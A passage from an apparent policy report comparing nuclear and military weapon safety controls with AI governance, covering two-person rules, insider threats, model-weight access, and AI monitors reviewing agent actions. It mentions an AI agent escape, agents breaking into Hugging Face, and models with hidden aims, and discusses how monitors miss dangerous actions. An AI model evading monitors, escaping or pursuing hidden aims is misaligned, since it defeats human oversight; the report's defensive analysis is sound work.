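The three holders could be a developer, a regulator and an independent body. The figures would be worse in practice, because all three holders might rely on the same safety report or give in to the same political pressure. The independent body would also need enough technical staff to form its own opinion, or it would approve whatever the developer sent.

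This arrangement suits rare decisions with lasting effects, such as publishing weights, moving them to another country or removing the restrictions on a model's cyber abilities for a large group of users. The developer could still handle everyday access under published rules, since a customer who needs help with a program can't wait for a regulator. But the split would work only if the developer's engineers could not unlock the model by themselves. A company that kept a copy of the full key for emergencies would have the same problem as Wiesner's custodian, who carried the number for the weapon's lock in his pocket.

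## The two-person rule and trusted staff

At least two people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to an American nuclear weapon. The Department of Defense handbook calls this two-person rule the most important part of procedural security. Under the handbook, both people must hold a security clearance and a certification from a reliability programme, and each must know the task and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised action. Splitting a key so that no single holder can use it is a technical version of the same rule.

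Under the two-person rule, the second person must understand the task. If a technician is replacing a part in a warhead, an armed guard standing nearby does not count, because the guard can't tell whether it is the right part.

### Screening and inspection

The Department of Defense and the Department of Energy each run a reliability programme, and nobody outside these programmes may go near a nuclear weapon without an escort. Candidates go through a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a check of their records and qualifications, and an interview in which they can disclose anything that might count against them. A certifying official then decides whether to certify them. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) adds that the military programme includes drug tests and people in some command-and-control posts also face random polygraph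 examinations. The certifying official and others must keep everyone under "frequent and consistent" observation.

People who no longer meet the standard lose their certification and their nuclear duties. An earlier version of the policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5210.42* (2012), specifies that removal is neither a punishment nor grounds for discipline. The purpose is probably to make it easier for people to admit to a drinking problem, or to report a colleague's.

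Inspectors also visit nuclear units to watch crews at work and check that they follow the procedures.

### What a second person adds

As a made-up example, suppose a technician makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 tasks, and a partner misses one in 100 of those mistakes. Then one task in 100,000 ends with an uncorrected mistake. As with two strong links, this holds only if the two people fail independently. They may not if both are at the end of a long shift or learned the same wrong procedure.

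The arithmetic is different for deliberate acts. If one employee in 1,000 would misuse a weapon, a randomly chosen pair has a one in a million chance of containing two such people. But a person with bad intentions may try to choose their partner, and there is about an 18% chance that at least one of 200 colleagues would be willing to help. It therefore matters who assigns the pairs.

Scott Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that an insider threat that is unlikely on any given day becomes very likely over time. He pointed out that every American military service has had a spy, a dangerous leaker or a terrorist in its ranks. A site with a one in 10,000 chance of a serious insider act each day would have about a two in three chance of at least one such act over 30 years.

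Screening reduces the number of people who would do harm, and the two-person rule limits what each of them can do alone. Both depend on colleagues who notice a problem and speak up.

### Six warheads that nobody missed

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. The flight was meant to be a routine transfer of 12 missiles without warheads, carried in two groups of six, each on a frame called a pylon. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains how the error happened. Staff at Minot had decided to send a different pylon in place of one of the original two. They changed the movement plan but not the internal documents that crews used from day to day. Those documents still listed the original pylon, and nobody had removed its warheads.

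Four checks should have caught this. The crew that opened the storage building had to verify what was inside every missile and did not do so properly. The crew that towed the missiles, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew each had to verify the load again, and none of them followed the procedure. Everyone believed the missiles were inert, so nobody expected a check to find anything. If the checks had been independent and each had missed the warheads one time in 100, all four would have failed together once in 100 million movements.

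The checks had also been getting weaker for years. The first check should take about 45 minutes, but crews had begun hitching up the trailer before it was finished. Minot had once marked inert missiles with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 it used a sheet of paper. Crews had stopped signing for bomber weapons by serial number at each handover, though missile crews still signed for theirs. Some people did not think an instruction to "verify" the payload meant looking at it.

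A crew at Barksdale found the warheads by following the correct procedure. The Air Force then removed seven leaders from their posts and temporarily decertified 90 people, according to *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), the record of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on the incident.

Officials disagreed about the cause. Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell told the senators that discipline had broken down among "a small group of airmen" at the two bases, and that the Air Force's nuclear policies and procedures were sound. The Defense Science Board blamed more than a decade of declining attention to nuclear work across the Department of Defense. B-52 crews and weapon handlers estimated that they spent only 5% to 20% of their time on nuclear work. The Board has the better evidence, because its members found the same confusion about the rules among crews not involved in the flight.

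Inspectors had missed the decline too. A readiness inspection sometimes required a unit to prepare only one aircraft. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the Board's inquiry, told senators that the scope of inspections was "too thin", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. But in a later review, the Board recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units, as Kristensen reported in *Defense Science Board*, so more inspections were not an obvious remedy.

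### Cheating at Malmstrom

Investigators discovered the next large failure by chance. While looking into drug allegations, they examined the phones of three missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and found answers to a monthly proficiency test. At first the Air Force identified 34 officers who had taken part in the cheating or known about it. The chief of staff said that none of them had told their leaders, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

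The U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) gives the official findings. Four officers were at the centre of the sharing, which may have gone on from November 2011 to November 2013. The commander's investigation reviewed 88 cases and substantiated 79, including officers who had only known about the cheating. Nine leaders lost their posts and the wing commander resigned, although none had been directly involved.

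The pass mark was 90%, and investigators concluded that nobody had needed to cheat to reach it. Officers cheated to get 100%, because commanders sometimes used the scores to decide promotions. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who ordered the investigation, described an unhealthy emphasis on perfection and a fear of failure that kept people from admitting weaknesses. Crew members thought that any error could end their careers, although losing a certification was not officially a punishment.

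Malmstrom had about 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014). If all 79 substantiated cases were among them and the Air Force had paired officers at random, two-thirds of the two-person crews would have included at least one officer who had cheated or kept quiet, and in about one crew in six, both officers would have done so. Cheating on a test is very different from launching a missile, and Wilson said the weapons were never at risk. But the two-person rule requires both members of a crew to know the task, and the tests were part of the evidence that they did.

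Shared training seems to have been part of the cause. The investigators found evidence that instructors at the missile school in California had "conditioned" students to "expect help on tests", the Observer-Reporter wrote. They also accused leaders of demanding high scores while tacitly condoning rule-bending, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*.

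In October 2013, two months after failing an inspection, the wing passed another with what its commander called a "perfect score" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine). That inspection did not uncover the cheating, which may still have been going on.

### When more guards make things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire. Extra guards can fail for the same reason as existing ones, and one of them may be the threat. Each guard may also pay less attention because others are on watch too, and managers who feel safer may take more risks.

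An extra guard can increase the danger. Suppose, for example, that a site has a 1 in 100 chance of an outside attack each year, and that each guard independently fails to stop an attack 10% of the time. Each guard also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of turning against the site, and can do so alone.

| Guards | Successful outside attacks per 10,000 years | Guards who turn per 10,000 years | Total |
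|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 4 | 4.01 |

A second guard helps a great deal, but a third makes the site slightly less safe. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's three mechanisms with a more elaborate simulation of a generic security system. Shared failures could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse, but overconfidence did not cause the system to backfire.

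Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, agreed that guards, unlike spare parts, affect one another's performance. But in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) also noted that a larger force makes a two-person rule possible. This rule changes the calculation in the table. If no guard can act alone, a traitor needs a partner, and four guards form only six possible pairs. If guards turn traitor independently, the chance that both guards in some pair have turned is about six in 100 million. Russia's nuclear guards use a three-person rule, which makes a conspiracy even harder.

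Guards can be the threat. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which Bunn and Sagan later wrote for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Guards may have had more opportunities to steal than other staff, so the figure doesn't show that they are less honest. But it suggests that managers should apply the two-person rule to the guards who enforce it.

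### Two-party control of model weights

AI developers have a similar problem with model weights, because some employees need access to them and one dishonest employee could copy them. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) with its Claude Opus 4 model. They included two-party authorisation, under which one employee cannot access the weights without another's approval.

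In a typical system of this kind, an engineer requests access for a stated purpose, and a second authorised employee reviews the request. If the reviewer approves, the software issues a temporary credential and records both names. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave its network. Since the weights are a very large file, the limit could give staff time to notice a theft.

A hurried engineer cannot skip the software's approval step the way crews could skip the checks at Minot. But the software can only require the second employee to click a button. An approver who trusts the engineer, or who does not understand the request, may click it without checking, like the crews who thought they could verify a missile without looking inside. The rule also fails if one administrator can alter the approval system alone.

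Many developers' security plans draw on a scale that RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2024. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the attackers a developer should be able to stop.

| RAND level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations |
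| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND also advised developers to keep weights on a few closely monitored systems and give fewer people access. Anthropic's ASL-3 is a separate standard, despite the similar number, and has its own list of attackers to defend against. Anthropic's May 2025 revision excluded sophisticated insiders from that list. Two-party authorisation should still make an insider's job harder, but Anthropic did not claim it would stop a determined one.

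Outsiders have little evidence about how well such controls work. Anthropic's announcement described them but did not report how often approvers refuse a request. Stelling and colleagues scored safety policies on what companies had written, and the outside investigators who visited OpenAI in 2026 studied how its agents behaved. An inspector could learn more by sending approvers fake requests that they should refuse. If they refused 100 out of 100, their true failure rate for requests of that kind would probably be below 3%. The result would mean little, like the perfect scores at Malmstrom, if the approvers knew which requests were fake.

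AI companies also lack a full equivalent of the nuclear personnel reliability programmes. They can check a candidate's background and monitor work accounts, but American law bars most private employers from using polygraphs, and few engineers would accept military-style supervision of their private lives. With less screening, a company has to rely more on limiting what each employee can do alone.

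### Approving training, internal use and release

Copying a file is a single act that software can block until two people agree. Starting a training run, using a new model inside the company and releasing it to the public are longer processes, and the danger may only appear later. The people who approve these steps will usually read the same safety report. If the report is wrong, they are likely to make the same mistake, just as the crews at Minot all believed the missiles were inert.

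Internal use has had the least oversight of the three. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) found that governance of highly advanced systems used only within their own companies "appears absent", though they acknowledged that little is public about what companies do. Companies usually have their most capable models in internal use first, possibly with fewer safeguards than the public versions. One of the main risks the paper describes is that a company might unknowingly use a model with hidden aims to help build the next one.

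Stix and colleagues looked for lessons in the regulation of dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides. They recommend tiers of internal access to AI models based on what each person's work requires, and possibly on a security clearance. A new body would oversee decisions about internal use, and a separate team would help enforce the rules through technical monitoring and human review. Companies would also share information about the models with selected government agencies.

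This comes closer to the two-person rule than adding another signature does, if the board has its own staff and evidence. The second approver should not gain from a launch and should be able to order new tests. The senior managers who could veto a training run under OpenAI's September proposal would gain from a launch.

An approval also needs limits. A board might allow a model to write code in a closed test environment, and a team might later give it internet access and a shared password. Each change may seem minor to the people making it, just as hitching up a trailer early seemed minor at Minot. The company should require a new approval whenever a model gains a new tool or permission.

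### An AI monitor as the second person

Nuclear work is slow enough for people to watch each other. In 2013, the crews controlling America's 450 land-based missiles stood more than 16,000 alerts, each lasting 24 hours. If each of the about 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident had needed one approval an hour, they would have needed more than 16,000 approvals in 14 hours.

A company would need 100 reviewers on duty at all times if each request took five minutes to review, and 900 if each took 45 minutes, as the first check at Minot was supposed to. No company is likely to pay for this, so another AI model has to serve as the second "person" for most actions. It can review requests in seconds without getting tired, and it can have more knowledge of the task than many human reviewers would.

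A monitor may share errors with the model it watches. Human partners share errors too, as the crews at Minot did, but a company can at least pair people with different training. Copies of the same monitor would probably all miss the same dangerous action, so one flaw could affect thousands of reviews.

Suppose the monitor clears 99% of requests and sends the rest to a person. At 1,200 requests an hour, the person would have 12 to review each hour, which is full-time work for one reviewer. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and the monitor clears 10% of those, about two dangerous actions a week would go ahead without human review. Checking a random 1% of the cleared requests would catch only about one dangerous request a year. Planting known bad requests would reveal the monitor's weaknesses much faster, but only for the kinds of danger the testers had thought of.

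Sagan's other warnings also apply. A reviewer who has agreed with the monitor hundreds of times may stop checking requests closely, and managers who trust the monitor may give agents more freedom. The monitor could itself become an insider threat, since it needs access to the records of everything it checks. Stix and colleagues list monitoring models among the few kinds of smaller, specialised systems whose internal use could pose severe risks.

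A second person must also be able to act in time. After the September escape at OpenAI, a person was reviewing the alert within about 18 minutes. That would be quick for a missile convoy, but 1,200 agents each acting every ten seconds would complete about 130,000 actions in that time. A company can let most of these go ahead and review them afterwards. But an agent should have to wait for a person's approval before doing anything irreversible, such as sending model weights outside the company, even if that takes 45 minutes.

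## What conventional and autonomous weapons must prove

Graded assurance means that the more harm a failure could do, the more evidence people must produce before they go ahead. As a simple example, an AI agent might be allowed to read files freely but have to wait for approval before it does something irreversible. Armed forces depend on this principle because they own millions of items and could not give every truck and radio the scrutiny that a nuclear weapon gets.

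### Severity, probability and a signature

The US Department of Defense's general safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, applies to systems of every type, from vehicles to missiles. Engineers list the ways a system could cause harm, then rate each hazard by how severe the outcome could be and how likely it is over the life of one item. The four severity categories also cover environmental damage.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
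|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal (3) | At least one lost working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | No lost working day | Under $100,000 |

Engineers look up the two ratings in a matrix to find the level of risk. The risk levels below come from a 2012 briefing by NDIA, an American defence industry association. The probabilities in brackets are the standard's own examples.

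| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in 1 million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

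The risk level determines who may accept the risk. Under the policy described in the NDIA briefing, the programme manager could accept Low and Medium risks. Serious risks required acceptance by the executive who oversees a group of programmes, and High risks by the official in charge of buying equipment for the whole service. They had to accept each risk before the system exposed people, equipment or surroundings to it. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the system's users must also formally agree, according to AcqNotes' *element 7 accept risk and document*.

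Suppose the battery of a small attack drone can catch fire while a soldier is carrying it. The fire could kill, so the hazard is Catastrophic. Engineers estimate that one drone in 20,000 will catch fire this way, which is Remote, so the risk is Serious. If the executive accepts the risk and the army buys 100,000 drones, the army should expect about five fires. A better battery might cut the chance to one in 2 million. The hazard would then be Improbable and the risk Medium, and the programme manager could accept it alone. The standard gives priority to design changes like this. Engineers should remove a hazard by design if they can, and rely on warnings, training and protective clothing only when better measures are not feasible.

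The matrix is quick to use but crude. The Remote level covers a thousandfold range, so a battery fire rate of one in 1,100 drones gets the same rating as one in 900,000. Across 100,000 drones, the first rate would mean about 91 fires and the second probably none. The highest severity level also starts at a single death, so an accident that kills one soldier and one that destroys a city are both Catastrophic. If both are Improbable, both are Medium risks. A programme can adopt a different matrix with formal approval, but the standard one could not replace the Walske criteria.

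A bigger difference from the nuclear rules is that MIL-STD-882E doesn't forbid any cell of the matrix. Walske's limits are requirements the weapon must meet. Under MIL-STD-882E, a programme needs a signature to accept a risk, and a sufficiently senior official can accept even a High one.

The Department of Defense seems to regard that signature as essential. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes a search for a civilian standard to replace MIL-STD-882E. Of the 31 candidates considered, only one looked viable, and the group rejected it too, partly because it had no compulsory risk matrix and did not require approval before people were exposed to a hazard.

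### Grading software without probabilities

For software, MIL-STD-882E has engineers rate how much control the software has instead of how likely it is to fail, because they can rarely estimate how often a particular software function will fail. Software with the most control operates dangerous hardware by itself, with no chance for a person or another device to step in. Software with the least control only supplies information to a person who makes the decision.

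The software's degree of control and the severity of the hazard together determine how much work the developer must do. For software with the most control over a catastrophic hazard, the developer must analyse the requirements, architecture, detailed design and code, and then test the safety functions in depth. As control or severity falls, the developer can leave out the code analysis, then the design analysis, and eventually everything but the safety tests. If a developer skips work that the top level requires, the standard treats the remaining risk as High.

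This is a sensible answer to the problem that Butler and Finelli described, because it requires evidence that engineers can collect. But it works badly for a trained AI model. Nobody can review the model's parameters line by line, so engineers can do the least analysis in the cases where the standard requires the most.

### Fuzes before and after arming

The military does set failure limits for one part of a conventional weapon, the fuze, which sets off the explosive at the right moment and must prevent it from going off earlier. The American design standard, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent accidental arming. Different physical conditions must release them, and at least one must respond to something that happens only after launch. In an artillery shell, these conditions are typically the shock of firing and the shell's spin in flight.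 A nuclear weapon's environmental sensing device works in much the same way.

The 1998 edition, MIL-STD-1316E, set these maximum failure rates. A later revision has replaced it, so a designer would need to check the figures against the current text.

| Phase | Fuze arms too early | Fuze sets off the explosive too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone deliberately starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
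| Until the munition leaves the launch tube, if it has one | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| From then until safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as reasonably practicable |

A munition reaches safe separation when it is far enough away that an explosion would no longer put the people who launched it at unacceptable risk. The limits loosen as the munition approaches that point, because a fuze must eventually arm to be useful.

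The first limit is the same number as Walske's limit for accidents, but it covers everything from the factory to the start of arming. For ordinary storage and handling, the nuclear limit is a thousand times stricter. An army with a million shells that exactly met the fuze limit should expect about one to arm or go off by accident during its life.

The gap is much larger after safe separation. The fuze standard protects the people who make, carry and fire the weapon, but there is no comparable numerical standard for what the weapon hits afterwards. Programmes set accuracy targets, but these describe performance and vary by weapon. Commanders must judge, under the law of war, whether an attack puts too many civilians at risk.

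Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E, issued in September 2023, moved slightly in that direction. It added the reduction of civilian harm to the requirements that engineers must identify at the start of a project. Hales lists features that the Department of Defense wanted safety reviews to consider, including ways to make a munition safe, abort an attack after launch and adjust the size of the explosion. Her account of the change includes no limit on how often a weapon may harm civilians.

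### One per cent of submunitions

Cluster munitions are a partial exception. They scatter many small bombs, called submunitions, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In 2008 the Department of Defense decided that, after 2018, it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. A 2017 policy dropped that deadline and let commanders keep using older types until replacements were available. Newly purchased munitions had to meet the 1% limit or have features that made unexploded submunitions less dangerous, such as self-deactivation.

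At a 1% failure rate, an attack that scatters 10,000 submunitions leaves 100 of them live on the ground. That rate is 10,000 times the limit on a fuze arming by accident, which is a different kind of failure because the fuze works too soon instead of failing to work.

The submunitions limit also changes the usual conflict between "always" and "never". A safety feature that makes a fuze harder to arm by accident can leave more submunitions unexploded. A nuclear weapon that fails to detonate mainly harms the country that ordered the attack, but an unexploded submunition endangers anyone who later walks across the field. Safety features that protect the crew could therefore put civilians at greater risk, unless a separate mechanism deals with the duds.

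### What Directive 3000.09 requires

With most conventional weapons, a person chooses the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so its makers must also show that it selects the right ones. The Department of Defense sets out the American rules in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The rules do not ban such weapons, despite frequent news reports that they do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

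The directive calls for "rigorous" checks of hardware and software and for tests under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get an operator's input before continuing. After a significant change to the software, testers must check that it has not weakened any critical safety feature. They must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves badly in service.

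Every weapon under the directive must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this refers to broader human decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require a person to control it by hand. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons and situations.

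That flexibility is justified because a ship's crew may have seconds to respond to a salvo of missiles, while the planners of a drone attack may have hours. But Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the standard has no formal or agreed definition. Reviewers can reject a design they think leaves too little to human judgement, but they cannot measure how far it falls short.

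Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. In the first review, the officials verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that realistic testing is planned. In the second, they verify the test results, operator training, the legal review and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in use.

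Several kinds of weapon do not need this senior review, though they still go through ordinary testing and approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships from sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships in the same way;
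- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to tell Congress about these waivers.

### Where the rules stop

The first exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, which may differ from what the weapon can do. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which could plausibly carry out a whole attack by themselves. In 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision to attack. A weapon run that way could count as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review, even if a change in settings or procedure would make it autonomous. The directive forbids commanders from making such a change without approval, but that rule is a much weaker barrier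 than a strong link.

The definition of a target group is also unclear in some cases. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, an operator sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks nearby, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that the operator selected or choosing targets themselves.

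Directive 3000.09 does not apply to mines, unguided munitions or autonomous cyber capabilities. If the military used an AI agent like those that broke into Hugging Face to attack an enemy's computers, the directive would not require a senior review, no matter how independently the agent chose its targets. The law of war and other rules would still apply.

Outsiders know little about how the senior review works in practice. According to a Congressional Research Service report quoted by Lawfare, no weapon was known to have gone through it as of 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive. Congress has since required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

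The evidence is better for the department's general guidelines for responsible AI, which date from a 2021 memo and cover other military software as well as weapons. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The division that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage, but monitoring is also among the requirements that an autonomous weapon must meet under Directive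 3000.09 before it enters service.

### A standard without a failure rate

Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum probability of failure. It focuses mainly on unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. It requires developers to reduce the probability of these engagements to "acceptable levels" but does not define them. Testing must meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences", which is a form of graded assurance without numerical levels.

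The directive makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomous functions. It does not specify the thresholds or whether they should be the same for every weapon. Its definition of failure rules out one easy way of meeting them, because reducing failures does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The always/never conflict recurs here, since the text protects the "always" requirement but leaves the "never" requirement to judgement.

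Testers could verify a moderate limit on targeting errors. By the rule of three, they would need about 3,000 trials without an error to show that a weapon chooses a wrong target in fewer than one in 1,000 engagements. They could run most of these trials in simulation and many of the rest with unarmed weapons on a range, which would cost far less than crash-testing 3,000 nuclear weapons.

However, the result would hold only for the conditions in the trials. An enemy who discovered that the weapon mistook a certain kind of bus for a troop carrier could exploit the error repeatedly. The forbidden event is also hard to count. Hitting the wrong vehicle is clear enough, but the directive's definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage, which depends partly on a legal judgement about each attack. A number would therefore need careful conditions, but it would still be useful. Even a limit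 for a fixed set of trials would let reviewers compare weapons and reject the worst.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. Annual reviews could be useful, since the directive's 2023 version came more than ten years after the original. The memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" was more contentious.

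A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona, a former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that he doubted the department could analyse the risks properly in 90 days (Gallego, 2026). He argued that weaker reviews could lead to weapons killing American troops, allied soldiers or local civilians. An ally might then stop the United States from using its bases or airspace, which would give an enemy a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. Gallego asked six questions, including whether the department had studied this danger and whether it told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

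Gallego's most useful argument is about manipulation. The 2023 directive already requires testing against adaptive adversaries, so shortening the tests would weaken the protection most relevant to his concern. But his letter objected to changes that nobody outside the department had yet seen.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by 10 November 2026, more than two months after the deadline. It may have finished the revision without announcing it. The law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so Congress should find out even if the public does not. Until the Pentagon publishes a new text, nobody outside the government can say whether it changes the senior review, the exemptions or the testing rules.

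### The Coons–Reed bill

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Coons and Reed (2026), would put much of the 2023 directive into law. The bill would make it official policy to "maximize" the use of autonomy and AI while keeping "continuous and rigorous human oversight". It would ban using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also make each approval expire after three years, whereas the directive requires a new senior review only when a weapon changes substantially.

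The bill divides autonomous weapons into Level 1, which pose little or no risk to human life if they fail, and Level 2, which pose a moderate to high risk. The review requirements are the same for both levels, so the assurance is not graded, and neither level has a maximum failure rate. The bill would make the under secretary for research responsible for both reviews of a weapon, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before it enters service. The directive, by contrast, requires three officials to agree at each review.

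One exception in the bill would allow a weapon that no operator continuously monitors, if the defense secretary finds it safer and more reliable for its purpose than supervised alternatives and no congressional defense committee objects within 30 days. This relative standard has some appeal in war, where keeping a safer weapon out of service may mean using a worse one. But a weapon could pass because the alternatives are bad. The same weakness applies where AI companies have judged their models against those of their competitors.

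*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted language close to the bill in its draft of the annual defence act. The committee's version would add a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could over time supply the failure rates that the rules now lack. The committee's version would also rely on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and Liang called the Senate text's prospects uncertain.

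### Counting delay as a risk

The Pentagon has shortened the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. Hegseth signed a memo with the changes in September 2026. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he reissued it in November. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change has created a new risk. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials are to grant interim approval while others finish the paperwork. Under the memo, commanders should weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon.

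MIL-STD-882E does not account for the harm that could result from not having a weapon. For a base under drone attack, that harm may be greater than the harm the weapon itself could cause. Including it is reasonable if someone estimates both risks with equal care. In practice, a commander can easily see the danger of waiting but may not learn of an untested fault until the weapon fires at the wrong aircraft.

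## Why the nuclear standard is stricter

A nuclear weapon has to meet fixed limits on accidental detonation, while a senior enough official can accept even a high risk from a conventional weapon. Several explanations for the difference are plausible, and one way to test them is to look for cases where the military treated two otherwise similar risks differently.

### Severity and expected deaths

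The obvious explanation is that a nuclear explosion could kill far more people, but simple arithmetic does not support it. Suppose an accident with a nuclear weapon has a one in a million chance of killing a million people. An attack by an autonomous weapon has a one in ten chance of killing ten people it should not. The expected number of deaths, which is the chance multiplied by the toll, is the same:

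0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 0.1 × 10 = 1

An army would use the autonomous weapon repeatedly, however, and nuclear accidents are rare.

| | Nuclear weapon in an accident | Autonomous weapon in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths each time | 1 | 1 |
| Times per year | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 1,000 |

By this measure the government should be stricter with the autonomous weapon. To bring its toll down to one death a year, engineers would have to cut the chance of a wrong strike from one in ten to one in 10,000.

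Severity can justify the stricter nuclear rule only if people treat very large disasters as disproportionately worse than small ones. In this example, a million deaths at once would have to be at least 100 million times as bad as ten deaths, although the toll is only 100,000 times as large. One argument for such a steep weighting is that a country can recover from ten deaths and learn from them. The autonomous weapon would make about 100 wrong strikes a year, so the army would soon notice and could repair or withdraw it, whereas the first failure of a nuclear weapon might destroy a city.

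Mello (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, reports that the Pentagon's design requirements put preventing a nuclear explosion first, the weapon's size and weight second, and preventing the spread of plutonium third. Both disasters involve the same weapon, owner and budget, so officials probably treat them differently mainly because a nuclear explosion would be more severe.

### War and public consent

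The political consequences of an accidental detonation could be worse than the explosion. A policy statement that Weaver quotes called for special care with nuclear weapons because of their "political and military importance" as well as their destructive power. A government that lost a base to a nuclear explosion might have only minutes to decide whether an enemy had attacked. Suppose the explosion killed a million people, and there were a 1% chance that the government would wrongly retaliate and start a war that killed 100 million. The risk of war would then double the expected deaths.

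An accident could also end public consent to the arsenal, at home or in an allied country. The crashes at Palomares and Thule produced no nuclear yield. Even so, after Palomares the Pentagon showed reporters the bomb it had recovered from the sea, hoping to reassure the public, and after Thule the Air Force ended the airborne alert within a day.

Politics explains these quick, visible steps better than it explains the engineering, since the government took decades to install safer switches that the public would never see. Political stakes are also not unique to nuclear weapons. Senator Gallego was discussing autonomous weapons when he warned that an ally might close its bases after an accident.

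### Weapons that wait and weapons that act

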